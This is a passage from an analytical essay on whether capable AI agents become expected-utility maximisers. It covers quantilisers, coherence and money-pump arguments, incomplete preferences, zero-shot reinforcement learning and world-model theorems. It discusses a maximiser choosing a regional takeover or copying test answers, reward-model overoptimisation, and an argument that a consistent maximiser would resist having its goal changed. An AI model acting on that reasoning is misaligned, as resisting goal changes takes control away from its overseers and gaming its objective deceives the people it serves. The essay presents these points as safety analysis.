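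Simon explains why goals are less informative about agents that run on habits. He calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals, given the constraints. Such behaviour depends only on the agent's goals and its environment. Simon contrasts this with procedural rationality, which concerns how the agent decides. To predict an agent that runs on habits, we need to know its procedure as well as its goals.

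The LessWrong participant who entered the texture contest on the programming site TopCoder did little maximising even when designing the program. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible divisions into two textures, and the programmer didn't search through them. The programmer did use hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the helpful ones, to tune some settings of the vision-inspired method. That step calculated a score, but the programmer considered it inessential.

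Tyler replied that he had never ruled out heuristics. A maximiser can use them to find options worth scoring, but it can also drop a heuristic when another one scores better. The contest program can't do this because it has nothing to compare its method with. It will divide an image into two even if the image has three textures.

The organisers' ranking suggests a short objective, accuracy on their test images. A strong maximiser might achieve it by developing a better theory of texture or by obtaining and copying the organisers' answers. The contest program would never copy the answers, because it only processes the image it is given.

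### Sampling from the better options

The quantiliser, a design by the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, takes an objective as input without maximising it. It needs a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. Apart from an action that straddles the cut-off, which gets a smaller share, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

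$$P(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the workshop's plans have these base probabilities.

| Plan | Base probability | Chance of 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work normal hours | 60% | 70% |
| Add a weekend shift | 30% | 90% |
| Hire a second machine | 9.99% | 95% |
| Take over every workshop in the region | 0.01% | 99.99% |

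The last two plans make up exactly the top 10%. With $q=0.1$, the quantiliser therefore hires the machine with probability 99.9% and attempts the takeover with probability 0.1%. Suppose the takeover would do £1 billion of harm that the objective does not include.

| $q$ | Chance of takeover | Chance of 100 items | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitates the base distribution) | 0.01% | 78.5% | £100,000 |
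| 0.1 | 0.1% | 95.0% | £1 million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 95.0% | £10 million |
| 0.0001 (maximises, in this example) | 100% | 99.99% | £1 billion |

As $q$ falls, most of the benefit comes early and most of the harm comes late. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, so the expected harm of any kind is at most $1/q$ times what it was. In MIRI's example of a 0.1-quantiliser, the expected harm is at most ten times that of relying on $\gamma$.

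Taylor also proves that no other rule achieves higher expected utility under this limit. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely, a harm that came only from that action would break the limit. The best rule therefore raises the probability of the top actions to this cap and drops the rest, as the quantiliser does. *When to use quantilization* contrasts this with ordinary maximising, which has no such guarantee if the objective leaves something out.

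The quantiliser solves a maximisation problem with a limit on how far it may depart from $\gamma$. No utility function over histories makes its behaviour the only best policy, because it chooses at random. A maximiser given the quantiliser's objective would choose the takeover every time, so the objective accounts for only part of what the quantiliser does.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If ordinary actions are already likely to cause disasters, limiting expected harm to ten times theirs does not make the machine safe. MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. A machine that makes six separate choices with $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence 10<sup>6</sup> times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which matters if the harm comes from the combination. It could quantilise over complete policies instead, and *Quantilal control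 for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this. However, a quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to hand its task to a maximiser, provided that $\gamma$ makes doing so very unlikely.

The quantiliser's rule is easy to use, at least for choosing among a language model's answers, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The usual method generates $N$ answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that this can go wrong as $N$ grows, because a larger search is more likely to find answers that the reward model overrates. They instead return a random answer from the top $1/M$, which is a quantiliser with $q=1/M$. With 1,000 answers and $M=10$, the program picks at random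 from the 100 highest-scoring answers.

In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the part of the error bound due to the reward model's mistakes grows with $N$ under the usual method, but depends only on $M$ under the alternative. They also show that the usual method does about as well with a carefully chosen $N$, and they expect it to remain the standard choice when people don't need to increase $N$ freely.

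Another design, described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), takes a target range as its input. The agent tries to make the expected total fall within that range, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. If one plan is expected to make 80 items and another 120, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected total of 100. If 100 is within the range, the agent has no reason to aim higher. The extra criteria are needed because an even chance of 0 or 200 items also has an expected total of 100.

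### What a shorter objective changes

A machine maximising a function built to match each agent's policy would still stop early like the manager, fill in the transfer form truthfully like Clara, and make the contest program's mistake with three textures. Running the agent itself would produce the same behaviour with less work.

A shorter objective may match the agent's behaviour in every observed case, partly because the agent's options were limited. The manager has never been able to take over a region, and Clara rarely gets the chance to prevent five future lies by telling one now. A strong maximiser can find more options, so it may depart from the agent's behaviour even in an otherwise familiar situation. Sometimes that is an improvement, as when a better theory of texture replaces a crude one. But the designer has never seen the agent choose among the new options, so the objective alone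 determines what the maximiser does with them.

If $\gamma$ is the agent's own behaviour, a quantiliser can act in ways between copying the agent and maximising the objective. With $q=1$ it copies the agent, and as $q$ falls it favours the better-scoring actions the agent might have taken. It still needs a copy or a good model of the agent to supply $\gamma$, and the agent's behaviour must vary. If the manager would always hire the second machine, $\gamma$ gives that plan a probability of 1, and the quantiliser will hire the second machine whatever objective it receives.

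## Would agents that do not maximise be driven to become maximisers?

A defender of the plug-in machine could grant that Omar, Clara and the workshop manager do not maximise, but reply that agents like them will not last. If they lose out by not maximising, capable agents, or the people who build them, will notice the losses and stop them. This reply usually rests on a coherence argument, which tries to show that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

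Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, sketched the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the version they inspired roughly as follows:

1. If an agent violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a trader could lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to losses of this kind.
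3. Such systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

The case for step 2 is that engineers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all strongly push AI towards competence, and that giving something up for nothing is incompetent. The conclusion is only that these systems can be described as if they maximised a utility function.

### Paying to go round in a circle

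Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple and £1.

| Trade | The agent now has | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | An apple | 100p |
| Pays 1p to swap the apple for a banana | A banana | 99p |
| Pays 1p to swap the banana for a carrot | A carrot | 98p |
| Pays 1p to swap the carrot for an apple | An apple | 97p |

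The agent has its apple back and is 3p poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has an apple and one penny. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of independence with someone who pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. Allais's choices can lead to this. Suppose a person has an 11% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether they get £1 million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. The switch starts at the certain million. Beforehand, the person prefers a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If they reach the second stage, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move it back. They have then paid 2p to leave the switch where it started. If they don't reach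 the second stage, they have paid 1p for nothing. A person who foresees the second payment can refuse to make the first, so this particular trick depends on a lack of planning.

### If any behaviour counts as maximising

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion predicts nothing about what an advanced AI will do, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function over histories. His example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because someone has wired its motors to a random number generator. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply and stockpile spare parts, but the twitching robot does neither. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment.

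A utility function can also describe the fruit trader. Bales supposes that it values a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3. On that description, it got what it wanted each time, for 3p in total. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more familiar example. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

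This is a problem for the coherence argument. If utility can depend on the whole history, the fruit trader is already a maximiser and has no need to change. If utility can depend only on the fruit and the money, the trader's loss is real, but defenders of the argument still have to show that the trader cares about fruit and money and not about how it got them.

One answer is that training will turn agents into maximisers. Reinforcement learning usually rewards systems for results, so strategies that run in circles score badly, and training is very unlikely to produce a system that favours circular trades. This is a good reason to expect some trained systems to care about results, and Shah has never denied that people may build such systems. But it rests on how people train AI and does not depend on money-pump arguments. Levine likewise gives reinforcement learning as a separate reason to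 expect maximisers, alongside competition that weeds out exploitable agents. He adds that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own objective once deployed.

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument as sound but thought it missed a connection between utility functions and goals. A program that predicts the twitching robot could simply print "twitch" over and over. It could also model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement with the highest utility, but it would then be far longer and predict no better. In contrast, a program that predicts a chess program's moves is shorter if it assumes the chess program has a goal. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility, and he expected most systems more intelligent than humans to be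 goal-directed.

Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants things, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse pursues goals without being dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. That seems a reasonable answer about danger, but it doesn't repair the coherence argument, because an agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function that is short or useful for prediction. The fruit trader's time-sensitive function keeps the trader consistent, but it needs a new entry for every trade.

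### The preferences an agent really has

Grace's reply to Shah is the most convincing of these, because it applies coherence to the agent's own preferences rather than to its behaviour. Those preferences may conflict with one another even if an observer can find a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend, when $5 would have bought unrestricted use of the gym. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason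 to behave differently.

Grace compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

Pressure of this kind could come from the agent itself, its makers, or competition with more consistent agents. Grace expects it to produce a less conflicted version of the original agent. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a price of about 12, and is unlikely to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, so it will push harder towards whatever it wants.

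The makers may even object to preferences that are consistent. Suppose an AI values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. By its own standards, it has nothing to correct. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have paid $2 more than they needed to, and the owner has a reason to alter the AI.

All this makes it more likely that an agent with conflicting preferences will become more consistent. Grace does not claim that this must happen, and she notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also applies only to agents that already have something like preferences. A thermostat has none, so it would be under no internal pressure to become more consistent.

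### What the theorems require

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection to step 1. He argued that none of the theorems cited as "coherence theorems" shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else choose dominated strategies, although many writers had said they do. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

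The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a utility function. A similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Neither theorem covers trades or losses, so step 1 needs a separate argument that breaking each axiom leads to losses.

The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, it shows that a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero. Suppose someone scores three ways of dressing for a walk.

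| Strategy | Score if wet | Score if dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take an umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Wear a heavy raincoat | 5 | 1 |
| Take a broken umbrella | 3 | 3 |

If the chance of rain is $p$, the raincoat has an expected score of $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. The working umbrella is best when $p$ is below three quarters, and the raincoat is best when $p$ is above that. The broken umbrella is never best, because the working one scores higher whether or not it rains. But the table has a number for every result, which is possible only if the walker can rank them all. Nobody could fill in such a table for Omar, who can't rank his treatments. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

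Money pumps might fill the gap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a careful set in 2022, but his pumps for the other axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. A lot therefore depends on whether a trader can exploit somebody like Omar.

Shah thought Thornley was being too strict, since any summary of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some of its assumptions, and he offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any state to any other, with a negative amount if the agent would have to be paid to move. If no round trip earns a trader money, and the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it would have to be paid to go from C to A. Otherwise, the trip from A to B to C and back to A would be a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which is much less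 than step 1 needs. It also assumes completeness, as Shah had said, because the function gives a price for every move. By the end, they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about how badly earlier writers had erred.

### Omar and the trader

Omar prefers the long treatment at 71% of full health to the same treatment at 70%, and can't rank either against the gentle one. Suppose he is on the 71% treatment and a doctor offers him the gentle one. He doesn't prefer his current treatment to it, so he accepts. The doctor then offers the 70% treatment, and he accepts for the same reason. He has lost a percentage point of health and gained nothing. Omar's preferences allowed these swaps but didn't require them, whereas the fruit trader strictly preferred every fruit it bought to the one it gave up.

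If Omar keeps his current treatment whenever he can't rank the alternative, this doctor can't exploit him. John Wentworth suggested that policy for agents with incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). But the policy can make Omar miss a gain. Suppose he is on the 70% treatment, and a clinic offers the 71% treatment only to patients who have first moved to the gentle one. He refuses to move, so he stays at 70%.

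Thornley's rule is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Omar may switch from the 71% treatment to the gentle one, but he must then refuse the 70% treatment, because it is worse than the 71% one he turned down. Refusing it doesn't go against his preferences, since he has no preference between the gentle treatment and the 70% one.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would be worse than A too, and the agent would not have given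 up A.

The same foresight also solves the problem in the clinic example. Omar can see that moving to the gentle treatment gives him access to the 71% treatment, which is better than staying on the 70% one. He therefore moves, and afterwards he may either take the 71% treatment or stay on the gentle one.

The rule requires Omar to remember what he has turned down. His choice between the gentle treatment and the 70% one depends on his earlier choices, so a utility function over treatments alone would not predict it. The rule also offers little protection against surprises. If the clinic keeps its second offer secret, Omar may stay with the 70% treatment and never learn what he missed. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, which is bad luck and doesn't show that anything is wrong with one's preferences.

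Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalises the idea as a rule for choosing among complete plans. He proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can use it to avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even when chance affects the results. He also asks whether the rule would gradually fill in the agent's preferences, since every refusal restricts its later choices. This can happen to some extent when unforeseen options appear, but Petersen proves a limit for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups, at least one option in each group stays open, however many choices the agent faces. Omar's options form two groups, the long treatments and the gentle one, so the 71% treatment and the gentle treatment both stay open.

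A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts just like an agent whose complete preferences favour that plan. The post had already discussed a similar case, in which a mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay. Once the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water.

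The commenter has a point if we need the agent to behave flexibly halfway through its plan. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about. But the commenter's point does not help the coherence argument, because the mule has lost nothing by choosing arbitrarily and so would not avoid any loss by developing a preference for hay.

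### A contract over pizza

Thornley's critics also argue that agents like Omar, even if no trader can exploit them, could do better by filling in the gaps in their preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw Wentworth's earlier view that incomplete preferences are harmless. They imagine having to share a pizza while strangers offer them random swaps, which either of them can veto.

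| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may get stuck with mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with a probability chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

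Suppose they would otherwise finish with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. The contract might move ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another ten from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving mushroom at 30%, anchovy at 40% and pepperoni at 30%. John's expected utility rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with gaps like Omar's has an incentive to make such a deal with itself, and to keep making such deals until its preferences fit a utility function.

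The contract argument has weak points, which its proponents acknowledge. John and David ignore the future whenever they consider a swap, yet they think ahead when they sign the contract. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. Thornley replies that an agent that can plan ahead can follow Thornley's rule and doesn't need the contract, while an agent that can't plan ahead won't notice what it is missing and so is under no pressure to change. A designer with foresight might still fill in the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences.

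Even then, it may not help. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, which it can't rank. There is an even chance that B would have led to an improved A, and an even chance that A would have led to an improved B. If the agent picks A with probability $p$, it misses a sure gain with probability

$$0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so a fixed preference gains nothing. If the chances are 60% and 40% instead, always picking B reduces the risk to 40%. The incentive to complete one's preferences therefore depends on which offers the agent is likely to meet.

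Another reply is that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, we could build an equally capable and often simpler agent with complete preferences. This may well be true, and a designer might prefer the simpler agent, but it gives the existing agent no reason to change.

### Whether immunity is worth the trouble

Bales gives less weight than Thornley to the gap in the argument for completeness, and suspects that a money pump for completeness does succeed if we only want to predict how an AI will behave. He thinks the gap in step 1 is in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is 1%, or one in a billion. This may be odd, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it isn't guaranteed a loss. Mathematicians have modelled agents without assuming continuity, and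 even without assuming either continuity or completeness. An agent could therefore be safe from every money pump without maximising the expected value of any ordinary utility function.

Bales also doubts step 2. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Someone could in principle pump the board in the same way as the fruit trader. Companies face fierce competition and still hold votes, so presumably the danger is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

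An exploiter would have to know about the cycle, want to use it, and have the right goods to offer. Anyone that determined could use fraud or force instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Satisfying them also takes effort that designers could put into something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market. If the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, no real computer could satisfy the axioms exactly. Levine raises the same difficulty about computing power.

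An agent with cyclic preferences can see removing the cycle as a mistake. If the fruit trader builds a successor that no longer prefers apples to carrots, the successor might pay to swap an apple for a carrot, which the fruit trader would consider a waste of money. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards maximising, mostly in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This claim is plausible and considerably weaker than step 3.

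Recent papers still discuss the argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility. But he treats this as the standard assumption about choosing means to ends, and says he is sceptical of deriving it from sure losses. Levine (2026) views selection against exploitable agents more favourably, and presents it as a reason why competition may over time favour agents that a utility function describes well.

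### Some utility function, or any utility function

Suppose the coherence argument does work, and every capable agent ends up with preferences free of cycles and gaps. A utility function would then describe each agent's behaviour, and if Grace is right about how agents reform their preferences, that function would resemble what the agent wanted before. The agent with the red balls, for example, would settle on valuing a red ball at 12 blue ones. But this process would not give the agent a part where someone could change the 12 to 20, or enter an unrelated objective such as achieving checkmate.

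The pressure towards coherence could produce many maximisers, each with its own fixed objective built in, without producing a machine that maximises any objective plugged into it. It need not even produce maximisers, because the conclusion is only about behaviour, and a large enough table of moves can also behave coherently.

The pressure to become a maximiser may even make it harder to plug in an objective. Tarsney describes a common argument that a capable agent will usually try to preserve its final goals. If someone changes a machine's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the original machine has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that had become a consistent maximiser on its own would have the same reason to resist anyone who tried to plug in a new objective.

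## Machines built to take an objective as input

Designers can build a machine to take an objective as input, instead of waiting for a consistent maximiser to emerge and hoping that it accepts a new objective. Engineers have done this since the late 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. A user gave it a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with the requirements and effects of each. The program looked for a difference between the situation and the goal, then chose an action that reduced that kind of difference. If the action wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a battery, so getting a battery becomes a new goal.

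Modern planning programs usually take two input files. One describes the actions available in a domain, such as loading and driving lorries, and the other gives the starting state and the goal. To change the goal, the user edits a few lines of the second file. Users can therefore plug different goals into the same program, in any domain that someone has described to it. But writing the description takes work, and the program has to search for a new plan for each goal, which can take impossibly long.

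Much recent research tries to replace the hand-written description with learning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the aim as a single policy $\pi(a_t\mid h_t,g)$, which chooses an action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t$ and the task $g$. The designer trains the policy once and then changes only $g$.

### Training before anyone states the objective

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function and trains a policy for it. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the machine trains before anyone specifies a reward function. It is then given one and has to act well without further training or planning. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from Meta.

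The machine trains on transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, with no rewards. It learns features $\phi(s)$, a short list of numbers that summarises a state. Any vector $z$ of the same length defines a reward function, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top z$, which multiplies each feature by the matching entry of $z$ and adds up the results.

For each $z$, the machine also learns a policy $\pi_z$ and its successor features, which are the discounted total of the features it will encounter if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_z$ from then on:

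$$\psi(s,a;z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s,a,\pi_z\right]$$

The expected total reward of an action is therefore $\psi(s,a;z)^\top z$, and the policy takes the action for which this is highest:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a;z)^\top z$$

The policy and the successor features depend on each other, so training improves both together, over many values of $z$.

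When somebody finally supplies a reward function, the machine needs a sample of states labelled with their rewards. It finds the $z$ that fits the labels best by linear regression, and then follows $\pi_z$:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s)-\phi(s)^\top z)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

Suppose a robot lives in a corridor of five squares, at positions $x$ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and has learned the features $\phi=(1,x)$. Its owner wants it to wait at position 1, so she gives that square a reward of $r=1$ and the others $r=0$. The average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the five squares is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and the average of $\phi r$ is (0.2, 0.2). Dividing the first entry by 1 and the second by 2 gives $z_r=(0.2,\,0.1)$, so the robot acts as if the reward were $0.2+0.1x$.

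| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the owner wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best fit with features $(1,x)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Best fit with features $(1,x,x^2)$ | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The robot walks past position 1, the correct square, to the end of the corridor and stays there, earning no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in the middle, going to the end and staying there has successor features (2, 3), while stopping at position 1 has (2, 2). Multiplying by $z_r$ gives 0.7 for the end and 0.6 for position 1, whereas the owner's reward function would give 1 for the end and 2 for position 1.

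With a third feature, $x^2$, the fit is still poor, but the fitted reward is now highest at position 1, so the robot stops where it should. The features don't have to reproduce the reward exactly, as long as the errors don't change which policy is best.

### Rewards the features cannot express

The corridor robot's failure illustrates the method's main limit. Bagatella and colleagues' training produces optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features, and only if training has fully succeeded. For other rewards, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the shortfall in total reward is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap between the reward and its fit, plus a term for errors in the learned successor features. With $\gamma=0.95$, a gap of 0.1 could reduce the total by up to 4, while a reward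 of 1 at every step would add up to 20.

Designers therefore have to choose the features, or a way of learning them, before they know the objectives. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) optimises the features for an assumed distribution of later tasks, because the real one is unknown during training. The assumed distribution needn't be very informative, because the environment's dynamics already favour some features over others.

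*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced the forward-backward method, which avoids choosing the features separately. It learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ approximates how often the policy $\pi_z$ will visit $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. For a new reward, the machine computes $z_r=\mathbb{E}[B(s)\,r(s)]$ and takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. If the product were exact for every $z$, this would give the best policy for any reward.

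Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exactness requires the two functions to have at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. That would be 15 for the corridor if the robot can go left, go right or stay, but infinitely many for a robot arm that moves continuously. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount. They also found no guarantee that training converges, because the policies and the predictions keep changing each other.

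Di Ventura and colleagues propose a less ambitious remedy. The machine learns only to predict where the behaviour in its training data leads, then improves on that behaviour in a single step for each new reward. They note that the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it did 24% better on average than the original method across ten simulated control domains.

Adding features is also only a partial solution. Di Ventura and colleagues compared three methods in a grid of four rooms with 104 squares, small enough to calculate every error exactly. More features let the machine represent more rewards, but for two of the methods made it harder to learn accurately how behaviour varies with the objective. The methods traded one kind of error for another, and their total errors stayed about the same size.

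### How well they do on different objectives

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier reported that, given good data, the forward-backward method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward. Researchers have since used harder tests. Bagatella and colleagues tested their method on 65 tasks, some with camera images as the only input. It averaged 661 out of 1,000 on simulated walking, running and maze tasks, or 629 from images. It succeeded 38% of the time on a second set of tasks, which mostly involve crossing mazes or moving objects and have less varied training data. When it had to arrange two cubes, it succeeded only 3.6% of the time, compared with 20% for an older method.

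Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, kept the forward-backward method's training and changed how the machine chooses $z$.

| Objective | Forward-backward | With a better choice of $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged walker: spin | 982 | 994 |
| Two-legged walker: run | 454 | 456 |
| Cheetah: run | 125 | 190 |
| Point in a maze: reach top left | 890 | 905 |
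| Point in a maze: reach bottom right | 165 | 225 |
| Average of 16 such objectives | 593 | 627 |
| Arm: move one cube | 31% | 34% |
| Arm: move two cubes | 0% | 1% |

The same trained machine scores four times as high on one maze objective as on the other, although the two are equally easy to state. Some of the difference presumably comes from how hard each corner is to reach. Scores also depend a good deal on the set-up, since Bagatella and colleagues' method averaged only 553 when Asadulaev and colleagues tested it on these 16 objectives.

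A machine can also store a good policy and fail to find it. Asadulaev and colleagues trained one on random walks around a ring, where most of the recorded positions were near the inner edge. The regression therefore fitted each new reward well near the inner edge but poorly in the parts further out that mattered for the task. Their alternative method searches for a better $z$ by estimating which recorded states each candidate policy would visit and what reward it would collect there.

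Gaps in the data cause a related failure. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward move from a maze data set and asked for policies to reach two targets. The forward-backward method overestimated the value of the moves it had never seen and reached neither target. A version that assigns lower values to unfamiliar actions reached both. Jeen argues that real data sets are usually small and uniform, that real machines see only part of their surroundings, and that sometimes there is no earlier data.

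### Competence at many goals requires a world model

A machine that has to serve many objectives needs accurate beliefs about the world, whereas Dewey's maximiser can copy its agent without them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment is assumed to have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change. A simple goal is to be in some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

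A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes both a history and a goal and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $g$ of that depth or less,

$$P(g\text{ achieved}\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(g\text{ achieved}\mid\pi')$$

If the best possible policy would fix the machine or alert an engineer 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the agent need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or contain anything that looks like a plan.

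Write $P$ for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Theorem 1 is that for $n>1$, anyone who can consult the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$, $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the error is at most √0.0111, or about 0.105. The bound shrinks slowly as goals get deeper, and reducing it to 0.01 would take goals about 5,560 steps deep. An agent that fails much more often can still give the same bound if it can handle longer goals. With $\delta=0.9$ and $n=451$, the denominator is again 45.

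Rare events are an exception. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound for $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.021, or twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the definition while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### Reading probabilities from either-or goals

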